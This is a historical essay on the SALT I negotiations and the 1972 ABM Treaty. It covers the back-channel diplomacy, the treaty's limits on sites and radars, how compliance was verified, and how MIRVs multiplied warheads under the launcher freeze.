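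Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger proposed a MIRV ban because Congress wanted one, but designed the offer to fail by adding an inspection demand that they knew Moscow would reject. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of briefing notes defending the agreements, blame the Soviet Union instead. The notes contradict themselves on deployment, because they describe testing and deployment as the easiest activities to verify but also object that the Soviet proposal covered production and deployment, which were "essentially unverifiable".

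The evidence supports Kieninger's view of American intentions. In October 1969 Nixon told Kissinger that MIRVs were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on", and the State Department had already explained how to do without inspections. But the Joint Chiefs had insisted on inspections even under Johnson. A sincere offer might also have failed, because the Soviet Union had no MIRVs of its own and wanted to keep the right to test them. Kieninger accepts that nobody knows whether it would have agreed to remain without them.

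### No defence, capitals or missile fields

In March 1970 Nixon asked for four possible American positions, which the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* lists. The first allowed MIRVs and ABM systems on the scale of Safeguard. Two others either banned ABM systems or limited them to a defence of each capital, but only one of the two allowed MIRVs. The fourth added large, phased reductions to a plan that allowed MIRVs. Each department defended its preferred position at a meeting on 8 April, which Kissinger later compared to Kabuki theatre.

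A complete ban on ABM systems would have been the easiest limit to verify. It would have covered tests as well as deployments, so any interceptor test would have been a violation. Smith and Harold Brown, then a member of the delegation, both favoured a ban. The American side offered one in August 1970 as an alternative to defending capitals, but Nixon later forbade the delegation to pursue it.

A defence of the two capitals would have matched what the Soviet Union was already building. A system around Washington might have stopped a small attack and given leaders more time to issue orders in a large one. But officials doubted its military value and thought Congress might refuse to pay for it.

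Defending missile fields was easier to reconcile with the theory of stability than defending cities. It was also the only kind of defence the United States was building, at Grand Forks in North Dakota and Malmstrom in Montana.

In April 1970 the American delegation nevertheless proposed limiting each country to the defence of its capital. It is unclear how this happened, but Burr thinks that Kissinger made the choice and that he may have expected a refusal, which would have helped the White House persuade Congress to approve more Safeguard sites. Instead, the Soviet delegation showed interest. In August the CIA reported that Moscow had cut back its ABM plans, probably because it recognised that a determined attacker could saturate or exhaust the system. A year later, Kissinger admitted to Brown that he could not understand how the United States had come to accept capital-only defence.

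The United States had now offered to give up the sites it was building in return for one it had not started. Laird worried that if the Soviet response leaked, Congress would see no reason to pay for the rest of Safeguard.

### Safeguard as a bargaining chip

Congress was already reluctant to support Safeguard. In August 1969 the Senate had split 50–50 on it, and Vice President Spiro Agnew had cast the deciding vote to save it. According to *NSC Discussion of SAFEGUARD*, a State Department briefing paper (Spiers, 1970), the Pentagon still wanted the administration to reaffirm all twelve sites in January 1970. Congress began to fund only two of them.

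By January 1971 two of Kissinger's staff had concluded that Safeguard had almost no military value. A conservative estimate for the worst case in 1979 was that four sites would save only about ten more Minuteman missiles than no defence. A better system, with interceptors designed specifically to protect silos, might have ended any hope of an agreement, since the Soviet Union had already accepted limiting defences to capitals. The two advisers thought it "highly unlikely" that Congress would ever pay for a nationwide defence. They still wanted to continue with Safeguard because it might influence the Soviet position.

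Safeguard could be useful in the negotiations even if it protected very little, because Soviet planners had to allow for its expansion. But this worked only if they believed the United States would keep building it. Nixon met leading senators to ask them not to undercut him, and he insisted that his staff suppress any story that the administration had doubts about the programme. In May 1971 Laird pointed out that Congress would be less willing to pay for Safeguard once an agreement seemed near. Nixon therefore had to trade it fairly soon.

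The Soviet Union gave up its demand for an ABM-only agreement, and Safeguard was the main American programme it wanted to stop. But Kissinger also believed that Moscow was anxious for a settlement over Berlin and alarmed by the first American contacts with China. These pressures coincided in early 1971, and the American records do not show how much each contributed to the Soviet concession.

### The back channel and the announcement of 20 May 1971

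Kissinger had been meeting Dobrynin through a private back channel since February 1969. On 9 January 1971, at the Soviet embassy, he proposed that the United States accept an ABM agreement if the Soviet Union started no new ICBM launchers until the two countries had formally limited offensive weapons. The delegations would work out the details later. By 10 February Dobrynin had confirmed that the Politburo accepted the idea in principle, though it still preferred to deal with ABM systems alone.

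Nixon and Kissinger hid the back channel from the secretaries of state and defense and from Smith, whose delegation went on negotiating under other instructions. Nixon's orders of 11 March, paraphrased in the National Reconnaissance Office's *NSDM 102* (1971), were for the delegation to refuse a separate ABM agreement, begin by supporting a complete ban and raise a four-site Safeguard system in private. On 26 March Smith formally proposed four American sites at missile fields and one Soviet site at Moscow. Soviet negotiators found the idea absurd and asked why the United States would not keep to its own proposal on capitals.

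The secrecy also led to a more serious mistake. When Dobrynin wanted to leave submarine missiles out of the freeze, Kissinger agreed without consulting the officials who would have objected. The Soviet Union was building missile submarines quickly, and Kissinger spent much of the following year trying to bring their missiles back into the freeze.

In early May the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, suggested to Smith that they conclude an ABM agreement first and a freeze afterwards. Kissinger was furious that the official delegations might reach a deal before he did. In a telephone call on 11 May, he accused Dobrynin of bad faith and used the quarrel to make the Soviets stop treating capital-only defence as already agreed. Burr concludes that Kissinger was more concerned with getting Nixon the credit than with solving the diplomatic problem.

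The final argument was over whether Kosygin's private letter should say that the two agreements would be concluded "simultaneously". Dobrynin said that this was implied, and that returning to the Politburo for one word would cause delay and ill will. Kissinger settled for recording the American understanding in memoranda. At noon on 20 May, Nixon read a joint statement on television. It said that the two governments would concentrate that year on an ABM agreement and, "together with concluding" it, would agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons.

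The statement linked the signing of the two agreements but did not settle the order in which the delegations would negotiate them. Within days, Soviet negotiators said they would discuss the freeze only after the ABM terms were complete. Kissinger protested to Dobrynin and told the American ambassador in the Berlin talks to slow them down. Laird apparently noticed another imbalance, in the private letters, which referred to a "treaty" on ABM systems but only an "agreement" on offence.

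### How the two sides settled on two sites each

The delegations spent another year on the number of ABM sites. The table follows Burr's account of the main offers.

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | Capitals only | Interested in capitals only |
| August 1970 | Capitals only, or no ABM systems | Capitals only |
| March 1971 | Four missile-field sites for the United States, Moscow for the Soviet Union | Capitals only |
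| July 1971 | Each chooses its capital or three missile-field sites | Capitals only |
| September 1971 | Each chooses its capital or two missile-field sites | Capital and one missile field each |
| Early April 1972 | Two sites each, at least one of them at a missile field | Capital and one missile field for the United States, capital and two missile fields for the Soviet Union |
| May 1972 | Capital and one missile field each | Capital and one missile field each |

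The seemingly equal American choices in 1971 would have left the United States with several ABM sites and the Soviet Union with only its existing one at Moscow. Kissinger told Brown that August that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". He kept asking for them because the administration had requested the money from Congress and because the demand put pressure on the Soviet Union.

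In 1966 Aleksandr Shchukin had asked Timerbaev how anyone could forbid defence. In November 1971 he proposed that the treaty ban the defence of a country's whole territory. Smith took this as evidence that Moscow now accepted mutual deterrence. His delegation also suspected a tactical purpose, because a broad promise might help the Soviet side avoid specific limits on radars and future technologies. The United States readily accepted the ban.

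The breakthrough on sites came in April 1972, when Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary, suggested to two Soviet colleagues that each country defend its capital and one missile field. They were flying back to Helsinki from a skiing trip in Lapland, and he offered the idea as his personal view, but the Soviet government treated it as an official offer. On 22 April, during Kissinger's secret visit to Moscow, Brezhnev read him the proposal, with 100 interceptors at each site. Kissinger was irritated but accepted the two sites.

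### The Interim Agreement and its unequal numbers

The *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred both countries from starting new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, although they could complete those already under construction. It did not state the resulting totals, which are usually given as 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, though Kieninger gives the Soviet total as 1,607. A protocol set numerical limits for submarines.

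| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, including those under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers before replacements | 656 | 740 |
| Maximum submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

A country could reach its higher submarine limit only by retiring an equal number of older launchers on submarines or on land. If the Soviet Union had made all 210 replacements by retiring old ICBMs, it would have had 1,408 ICBM launchers left. Before any replacements, its combined total was 2,358 launchers, 38 per cent more than the United States' 1,710.

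Kissinger could accept these numbers because the United States had no plans to build more launchers during the five years. According to the 1972 briefing notes, MIRVs were the only US offensive programme under way, and the next US missile submarine would not be ready until the 1980s. The United States therefore gave up very little by agreeing to a freeze, and without one the Soviet lead would probably have grown.

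Launcher counts were also a poor measure of the balance. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the 1,710 American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 on the larger Soviet force. The agreement left out bombers, where the United States was ahead, and American aircraft based in Europe. Overseas bases gave the United States a further advantage by shortening its submarines' trips to their patrol areas.

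The Soviet side thought even the higher submarine limit only partly made up for these advantages. Semenov claimed the right to build more submarines if America's NATO allies expanded their fleets. Smith rejected the claim twice, and the two governments signed without resolving it.

The freeze restrained the Soviet Union less than its terms suggest. Kissinger recovered from his mistake over submarines largely by accepting the fleet of 62 that Moscow had originally wanted. The agreement barred both countries from converting light ICBM launchers into heavy ones, but the delegations could not agree on what a heavy missile was. The United States published its own definition and hoped that Moscow would respect it. It also dropped its demand for a ban on mobile ICBMs, saying only that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

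Before the signing, Marshall Wright, an official who dealt with Congress, warned Haig that few Americans would accept the argument that the Soviet Union had an active building programme and the United States did not. Most would ask, "if we needed a program, why the hell didn't we have one". The Senate soon demanded equal numbers in any later treaty.

### The American statement of 9 May 1972

The Interim Agreement could enter into force only at the same time as the ABM Treaty, but the two were less closely linked after that. The limits on offence would lapse after five years, while those on defence would continue indefinitely. The Soviet Union could in theory wait for the freeze to end and then resume its build-up while the treaty still restricted American missile defences.

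Smith tried to guard against this in a formal statement on 9 May 1972. He said that if the two countries did not reach a more complete agreement on offensive weapons within five years, American "supreme interests could be jeopardized", and that this would be a basis for leaving the ABM Treaty. The treaty allowed either country to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and Smith deliberately used the same language to name one such event in advance. He added that the next agreement should achieve a lasting reduction in the threats to each side's ability to retaliate.

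The statement was unilateral, so it did not oblige the Soviet Union to accept further limits. It also did not oblige the United States to withdraw from the treaty if the talks failed. Its force depended on whether a future president would carry out the threat, which would also end the limits on Soviet defences. When the five years ended in October 1977, the two countries had no second agreement, and the United States remained in the treaty.

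### Why rival factions supported the treaty

The Senate approved the ABM Treaty in August 1972 by 88 votes to 2. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the historian John Maurer attributes this wide support to the number of purposes the treaty could serve. He describes it as a compromise in 1972 between officials who wanted stability and officials who wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. Supporters of disarmament had embraced it by the 1980s, when they came to see limits on defences as a condition for deep cuts in offensive weapons.

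Smith and the secretary of state, William Rogers, belonged to the first group. They thought missile defences were dangerous whoever built them and wanted a permanent ban. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a much better ABM system than anything the Soviet Union could build. At first they wanted all twelve Safeguard sites. When Congress resisted in 1969, they came to favour strict limits, so that the Soviet Union could not build more than Congress would allow the United States to have. The treaty gave Smith's group its restrictions immediately. It also let Laird's group keep a working site, test ranges, research on new technologies and a right to withdraw, so they could hope to escape the restrictions once the technology and the politics had improved.

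Changes in the Pentagon's position support this reading. When the Senate seemed willing in 1970 to pay for more missile-field sites, Laird and Packard regretted the low limits they had supported and pushed for the four-to-one proposal. They later asked for thousands of short-range interceptors beside American silos while the Soviet Union kept its single site. People who had come to believe that missile defence was destabilising would not have proposed this. *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, a history from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, records a similar concern with relative strength in offensive weapons, where the secretary's office insisted that SALT must not make American inferiority permanent.

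Maurer's account, however, gives too little weight to Congress. Laird and Packard found the treaty attractive only after they had lost hope of building what they wanted. Burr attributes the weak support for Safeguard partly to its technical problems and partly to concern about the arms race and the military-industrial complex. By Maurer's own definition, opposition to the military-industrial complex is a motive for disarmament. People with that motive therefore affected the outcome in 1969 by making the alternative to the treaty harder to fund, well before they embraced the treaty itself.

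Nixon does not fit well into any of the three groups. He told Kissinger in May 1972 that he could not care less about SALT, and he had spent much of the previous year making sure that he, rather than Smith or Rogers, would get the credit for it. He wanted a successful summit in an election year, help with Vietnam and better relations with Moscow, and an arms agreement was useful for all of these.

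The argument also explains only the American side. It shows how US officials with incompatible aims could support the same text, but the Soviet government had to accept it too, and much less evidence survives about Soviet reasons. Timerbaev's memoir and the cuts to the Moscow system suggest that Soviet leaders had lost faith in a nationwide defence and wanted to stop a better-funded rival from attempting one. Those motives would combine stability with advantage, much as Maurer's theory predicts, but two pieces of evidence are not enough to establish them.

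## 1972–1976: what the ABM Treaty banned and how compliance was checked

The ABM Treaty entered into force on 3 October 1972. The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972) reproduces its sixteen articles in full. The heads of the two delegations had also initialled Agreed Statements to clarify the articles. The limit on interceptors takes up only a few lines. Most of the text deals with the harder problem of stopping either country from preparing a nationwide defence under another name and then completing it before the other could respond.

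### The general ban and its two exceptions

Under Article I, neither country could deploy an ABM system to defend its whole territory, "provide a base for such a defense", or defend a single region except as Article III allowed. The word "base" extended the ban to the groundwork for a nationwide system. In its analysis of the treaty for Nixon, the State Department (1972) said that radars capable of supporting a nationwide defense, for example, would break the treaty even if a country had deployed them for another purpose.

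Article III permitted two deployment areas, each a circle with a radius of 150 kilometres.

| | Around the capital | Around an ICBM field |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 100 | 100 |
| Interceptors at launch sites | 100 | 100 |
| ABM radars | Any number inside six complexes, each up to 3 km across, plus older radars already working | Two large phased-array radars and 18 smaller ones |

The rules for radars differed because each country already had a system under way. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its older radars around Moscow, and the United States was building two large phased-array radars at Grand Forks. The limits on launchers, interceptors and radars also covered equipment that was under construction, under repair or mothballed, so a country could not exceed them by declaring equipment out of service. Each side could have up to 15 additional launchers at test ranges.

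Article III limited where the equipment could be placed but did not limit the interceptors' range. A Spartan's range was about five times the radius of a deployment area, so two neighbouring sites might together have defended a whole region. An Agreed Statement therefore required the centres of the two areas to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. Even if all 200 interceptors had worked perfectly, they could have stopped only about 5 per cent of the warheads on Soviet missiles in 1972, by Haig's count.

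### Mobile systems, air defences and allies

Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Fixed sites take a long time to build, and the construction is visible, but a country could build mobile launchers in factories and move them into place at short notice, and satellites would have trouble counting them. Weapons in orbit would not stay over one permitted area, so they would almost inevitably defend a wider one. The ban began at the development stage because a country that had tested such a weapon could put it into production quickly. The negotiators did not ban research, since neither government could see inside the other's laboratories.

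The same article banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly, and an Agreed Statement extended the ban to interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead. Any of these would have increased the firepower of 100 launchers without changing the count. The two governments failed to ban MIRVs, which allowed the same kind of increase for offensive missiles.

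Article VI prohibited both countries from giving non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars the capability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, and from testing them "in an ABM mode". The Soviet Union had a huge air defence network, with more than 10,000 surface-to-air missiles by the 1980s, according to the National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*. If engineers had modified even a tenth of them to stop ballistic missiles, the country would have had ten times as many interceptors as the treaty allowed at one site. The testing ban was easier to check than the ban on capability, because an outside observer can watch a missile fly against a target but can only guess what it might do in a war.

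Article IX barred both countries from transferring ABM systems to other states or deploying them abroad, and an Agreed Statement extended this to blueprints. Without the article, the United States could have placed interceptors in allied countries, or helped its allies build their own, while staying within its limits at home. The American delegation insisted that the article set no precedent for offensive weapons, which mattered because Britain's missile submarines carried American missiles.

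### Why large radars were the main safeguard

An interceptor of the 1970s was useless without a radar to find the warhead and guide the interceptor towards it. Factories could build interceptors indoors, and Article III capped only those at launch sites, not those in storage. But a large phased-array radar took years to build, in plain view of satellites. In 1986 the *Los Angeles Times*' *U.S.-Soviet Radar Race Could Stall Arms Control* judged that the pace at which the two countries could build these radars was probably the tightest limit on how fast either could break out of the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating*, which accused Moscow of systematic violations, also called battle-management radars the "long leadtime component" of any ABM system.

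Suppose a country needs five years to build the radars for a nationwide defence and two years to build the launchers and interceptors. If its rival notices the radars after one year, the rival has four years to add warheads or decoys. If the radars are already in place and only the launchers and interceptors remain to be built, the rival has less than two. A country preparing to break out of the treaty would therefore want to build its radars first and give some other reason for them.

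Both countries needed large radars to warn them of an attack. Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's own territory and facing outward. A radar on the coast can detect warheads approaching from overseas, but it cannot follow them once they have passed behind it towards targets inland. It is also more exposed to attack than one in the interior. The rule also barred new early-warning radars in allied countries, though the United States could keep those it already had there.

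Another Agreed Statement limited the size of phased-array radars built for other purposes. The negotiators measured a radar's "potential" by multiplying its average power in watts by its antenna area in square metres. More power produces a stronger echo, and a larger antenna collects more of it, so the product is a reasonable guide to how much sky a radar can search in a given time. The limit was three million, the figure the two sides had agreed for the smaller of the large radars at Grand Forks. A radar with an average power of 10 kilowatts and a 300-square-metre antenna, about 17 metres on each side, would be at the limit.

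The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) shows the weakness in this rule, which exempted radars used to track objects in space or verify the treaty, wherever they stood and whichever way they faced. A radar that can track satellites may also be able to track warheads. The exemption became important in the 1980s, when the two governments argued over a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk.

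The safeguard also depended on radars remaining slow to build. A State Department report of July 1979, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), described a new Soviet ABM system with one type of radar that crews could put up in months. A complete site would take about half a year to build. This shortened the warning time, but the department still thought that a nationwide system would take years and that the new radars were not mobile enough to violate Article V.

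### Defences that nobody had invented yet

The negotiators also had to decide how the treaty would treat a defence without interceptors, launchers or radars, such as a powerful laser. Article II defined an ABM system by its purpose, countering strategic ballistic missiles in flight, and described it as "currently consisting" of those three kinds of component. Article III banned all ABM deployments except the interceptors, launchers and radars it specified. The State Department concluded in June 1972 that the treaty would not permit either country to deploy a new kind of system.

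Agreed Statement D set out what the two countries would do if ABM systems appeared that were "based on other physical principles" and had components that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars. Specific limits on such systems would be "subject to discussion" in the joint commission and to agreement as amendments to the treaty. Since an amendment needed the consent of both governments, either could prevent the other from lawfully deploying a new system. Devices that only assisted existing components were allowed, so a sensor could help a radar to aim but could not make the radar unnecessary.

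Statement D did not mention development or testing. Under the State Department's 1972 reading, a country could develop and test a laser at a fixed site on land, but Article V prohibited developing or testing a space-based one. The Reagan administration disputed this reading in 1985.

### Checking compliance from outside

Under Article XII, each country checked compliance with its own satellites, radars and listening posts, known as national technical means, and neither had inspectors on the other's territory. Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner on the joint commission, told senators in 1979 that improvements in American intelligence had made the agreements possible. He also said that in about 1966 American planners had begun to focus on limiting launchers instead of missiles, because launchers were easier to monitor. The ABM Treaty similarly restricted fixed sites, large radars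 and flight tests, which outsiders could observe, and largely ignored what happened inside factories and laboratories.

Under Article XII, the two governments also agreed to tolerate some spying, after years of trying to hide their weapons from each other. Each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, so it could not, for example, attack a satellite that was photographing its missile fields.

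They also promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification, although neither had to change its existing practices for building and repairing weapons. American officials noticed a substantial increase in Soviet concealment in 1974. They raised it with Moscow, and by early 1975 they had concluded that the concealment was no longer increasing. It had not prevented them from verifying the two agreements.

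The ban on concealment was difficult to apply because it depended on intention. A Soviet complaint under the same clause in the Interim Agreement illustrates the problem. From 1973, American crews working on Minuteman silos covered them with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet (250 square metres), nearly four times the size of the largest earlier ones. The United States said the shelters were only for protection from the weather. Soviet officials objected that the shelters hid the silos from satellites, which was true whatever their purpose. The United States reduced the shelters' size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

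### The Standing Consultative Commission and the SA-5 radar

Satellites and radars could show that something had happened but often not why. Article XIII therefore created the Standing Consultative Commission, where each country could ask the other to explain ambiguous activity. The *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* urged appointing the American members quickly so that they could spot compliance problems early. The commission held its first session in Geneva in May 1973 and then met at least twice a year. Each side had a commissioner and a deputy, and the Soviet commissioner was General G. I. Ustinov. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), the privacy of the meetings allowed direct and frank exchanges about weapons.

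The commission had no power to investigate, rule on a dispute or punish a violation, and any information a government provided was voluntary. It first worked out how each side should dismantle surplus equipment. The United States had stopped building its second ABM site, at Malmstrom, when it signed the treaty, and finished dismantling what it had built there by May 1974. When Soviet officials asked about one detail, the Americans showed them photographs of the site before and after the dismantling.

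The commission first took up compliance disputes in early 1975, at a special session the United States had requested. According to a January 1976 paper in the Ford Library, officials compared intelligence reports with the terms of the agreements, and the president then decided whether to raise a question with Moscow.

Graybeal listed the SA-5 first among American concerns. Analysts had once mistaken this Soviet air defence missile for an ABM system in the Tallinn network. During 1973 and 1974, American observers found signs that an SA-5 radar had tracked ballistic missiles as they re-entered the atmosphere and approached a Soviet ABM test range. The Soviet Union might have been gathering data to turn the SA-5 into an ABM system, which Article VI prohibited, or it might have been using the radar only to measure the performance of its ballistic missiles.

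The rules did not settle whether the Soviet Union had tested an air defence radar "in an ABM mode". In April 1972 the American delegation had given a unilateral definition of such testing, which included a radar's measurements of a re-entering target but exempted radars used for range safety or as instruments. When the United States raised the question, Soviet officials denied any such testing and pointed out that the treaty did not limit radars used as instruments. A short time later, American observers saw that the activity had stopped.

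The Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement* (1978) gave the two countries a common definition. They agreed not to test air defence and ABM components at the same range at the same time, and not to use air defence radars there to take measurements of strategic ballistic missiles. This ruled out the explanation that had made the SA-5 activity ambiguous.

The commission had obtained a change in Soviet behaviour and later a clearer rule, without the Americans having to reveal their intelligence sources. But the commission never established what the radar had been doing, and the Soviet Union may have stopped because it already had the data it wanted. The stakes were also fairly low. The State Department thought the Soviet Union would have needed many more tests, and visible changes to the rest of the system, before the SA-5 could stop ballistic missiles. It had seen no such changes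 by 1979.

The Heritage Foundation held that the Soviet Union repeatedly tested air defence missiles at altitudes above 100,000 feet (30 kilometres) in what looked like an ABM mode. The State Department maintained that it had seen no test of any air defence missile against a strategic ballistic missile. Both had a stake in the answer, since the Heritage Foundation wanted to show that Moscow was cheating, and the department published its report while the administration was asking the Senate to approve a second SALT treaty.

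A clearer text would have prevented some of these disputes. Before signing, the American delegation listed the test ranges it knew of, only one of them Soviet. The Soviet delegation neither confirmed nor corrected the list, saying that national technical means were enough to identify the ranges. In October 1975 the Soviet Union installed an ABM radar on the Kamchatka peninsula, which was not on the list. The two sides had to establish whether a test range had existed there in 1972, and eventually agreed that one had. Graybeal nevertheless thought that definitions could be too exact. He argued that a numerical definition of testing in an ABM mode might have encouraged the other side to design its tests around the numbers, whereas general language left more room to challenge those tests.

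### Talks on offence and the right to leave

Article XI committed both countries to "continue active negotiations" on limiting offensive weapons, but it did not require them to reach an agreement, and the treaty did not lapse if the talks failed. Smith had tried to address this weakness in the bargain with his warning of 9 May 1972.

The treaty had unlimited duration, but Article XV let either country withdraw on six months' notice. Smith had borrowed the wording of this clause for his warning. The notice had to describe the events that had put the withdrawing country's "supreme interests" at risk. That country judged for itself whether the events were serious enough, and the other country had no right to appeal. The State Department described such clauses as standard in arms control treaties since the Second World War. The United States used this clause to leave the treaty in 2002.

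Either country could withdraw on six months' notice, much less time than it would have needed to build a nationwide defence. The rules on radars and mobile systems made this right tolerable because they ensured that a country would still have most of the construction to do when it left.

The two countries also had to review the treaty every five years. At the first review, in the autumn of 1977, they agreed that it was working and needed no amendment.

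### From two sites to one

On 3 July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol that reduced each country's allowance from two ABM sites to one, and from 200 interceptors to 100. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United States kept its defence of the missile field at Grand Forks. Each could switch once to the other kind of site if it dismantled the old one and gave notice during a review year, the first of which began in October 1977. Neither country ever switched. The reduction was easy to accept because the United States had never begun a defence of Washington and the Soviet Union had not begun one for a missile field.

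The United States soon closed Grand Forks as well. The National Academies date the site's deactivation to 1975, while NTI describes it as inactive from 1976. According to the National Academies, the United States judged the site to have "little military utility by itself". Soviet warheads could destroy its large radars, which would make the interceptors useless.

The Soviet Union kept its system running, although American analysts considered it technically inferior. American records contain little about its reasons. Moscow housed the country's leaders and military command, and even a poor defence might have stopped a missile launched by accident or a small Chinese attack. By contrast, a few dozen interceptors around a missile field would have protected only a small part of a much larger force.

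### What the two countries gave up

The two countries gave up very little existing equipment. Each kept the site where it had made the most progress, and the United States lost only the early construction at Malmstrom. Both continued their research. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Advanced Ballistic Missile Defense* (1977) concludes that the agreements had "little actual impact" on the Army's development programme.

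The treaty helped make the Grand Forks site useless by preventing the Army from building others, so the site's closure does not prove, as is sometimes claimed, that the United States gave up nothing by signing. But two of Kissinger's own staff had concluded by 1971 that a larger version of Safeguard would not be much better. The two governments were mostly agreeing not to buy the systems available in 1972, which did not work well.

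The United States and the Soviet Union gave up the right to build a network of battle-management radars, and to develop defences at sea or in space, before anyone knew what these might become. In return, each could stop planning for the worst that its rival might build. James Schlesinger, who became defence secretary in 1973, later recalled that in the 1960s American officials had considered expanding the force to 40,000 or 50,000 warheads to get through future Soviet defences. They only studied this option, and Congress might never have paid for it. But it suggests how much a government might spend to overcome a defence that did not yet exist and might never have worked.

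## 1972–1986: launchers capped while warheads multiplied

The Interim Agreement froze missile launchers but set no limit on warheads or bombers, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains. Because the attempt to ban MIRVs had failed, either government could replace a single-warhead missile in a silo with one that carried several warheads and still comply, and both did so on a large scale.

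### More warheads in the same silos

The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn’t* (Podvig 2008) reconstructs the Soviet ICBM force from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry. The last row of the table shows the number of missiles of each type multiplied by the number of warheads that type carried. The figures leave out the oldest missiles.

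| Soviet ICBM force | 1972 | 1979 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 1,293 | 1,416 | 1,398 |
| Missiles with MIRVs | 0 | about 550 | 778 |
| Warheads | 1,293 | nearly 5,000 | about 6,450 |

From 1972 to 1986, the number of launchers rose by 8 per cent, while the number of warheads grew fivefold. At its fastest pace, the Soviet Union added about 500 ICBM warheads a year.

The United States had started earlier. It had 1,054 ICBM launchers in both 1972 and 1979, but by 1979, 550 of them held Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, which brought the total number of ICBM warheads to 2,154. More of the new American warheads went on submarines. In 1979 the United States had 496 submarine launchers for MIRVed missiles, and one of these missiles, the Poseidon, had flown with as many as fourteen warheads. In 1972 Haig had estimated that there were about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700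 Soviet ones on the missiles allowed by the Interim Agreement. By 1986, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council table described earlier, the United States had about 8,000 warheads for its ICBMs and SLBMs.

Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the American lead in warheads would last as long as the agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. The United States did stay ahead in total strategic warheads. But Soviet ICBMs were much larger than American ones and could carry more warheads each, so the Soviet Union overtook the United States in warheads on land-based missiles, the ones that most worried American planners.

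### Why ten warheads per missile favoured the attacker

To see the reason for this worry, suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles, each in its own silo, and an attacker has to aim two warheads at a silo to be fairly sure of destroying it. Attacking every silo then takes 2,000 warheads.

| Warheads on each missile | Missiles needed to attack 1,000 silos | Missiles the attacker has left |
|---|---|---|
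| 1 | 2,000, twice as many as it has | (attack impossible) |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 667 | 333 |
| 10 | 200 | 800 |

If two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo, then with one warhead per missile the attacker can destroy at most 500 silos by firing its whole force. It then has no missiles left, while its rival has 500. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker can target every silo with 200 missiles and keep 800, carrying 8,000 warheads, to deter retaliation. Neither country has built a new silo, so the two situations are identical under a treaty that counts only launchers.

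MIRVs also make each silo a more valuable target. An attacker who uses two warheads against a silo destroys ten if the missile inside carries ten, rather than just one. In a crisis, this strengthens the pressure on both countries to fire before they lose their missiles. McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, called a MIRVed missile in a silo a "good killer, but not a good survivor" (quoted in Kieninger). MIRVs on submarines were less of a problem because the submarines were hard to find. The United States and Russia agreed in 1993 to ban MIRVs on ICBMs, but the ban never took effect.

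The example assumes that two warheads are enough to destroy a silo, which depends on their accuracy. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance R, its chance of success is 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²). If R and the CEP are both 400 metres, each warhead has a 50 per cent chance, and about 250 of the 1,000 silos survive an attack by two warheads each. If the surviving missiles carry ten warheads each, the victim can still reply with 2,500. With a CEP of 250 metres, the chance rises to 83 per cent, and only about 29 silos survive. An error of 150 metres in an intelligence estimate of the CEP can therefore change the conclusion.

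### The window of vulnerability

American analysts in the late 1970s used similar numbers. A common estimate was that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs by firing 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs. Critics of arms control warned that the early 1980s, before new American missiles were ready, would be a "window of vulnerability" in which Moscow might use this advantage to pressure the United States. They pointed especially to the Soviet lead in throw-weight, the total weight of warheads and related equipment that a missile can carry.

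American intelligence estimated that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s had a CEP of 220 to 280 metres. The Soviet test results that Podvig found put it at 350 to 430 metres. The Soviet Union did not deploy missiles with a CEP of 220 metres until 1988. By his calculations, its ability to destroy silos in 1991 barely matched what American intelligence had attributed to it a decade earlier.

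Soviet missiles were also less well protected than Washington believed. American estimates of the pressure a Soviet silo could withstand started at 5,000 pounds per square inch, but the strongest silos were built for 1,500, and about 40 per cent of all Soviet silos in 1979 were built for 150 or less. Soviet planners could expect about 300 of their ICBMs to survive an American first strike, while an American estimate of 1978 put the number at 650. Even if the American figures had been right, a Soviet attack would have left American submarines and bombers able to destroy most of the Soviet economy.

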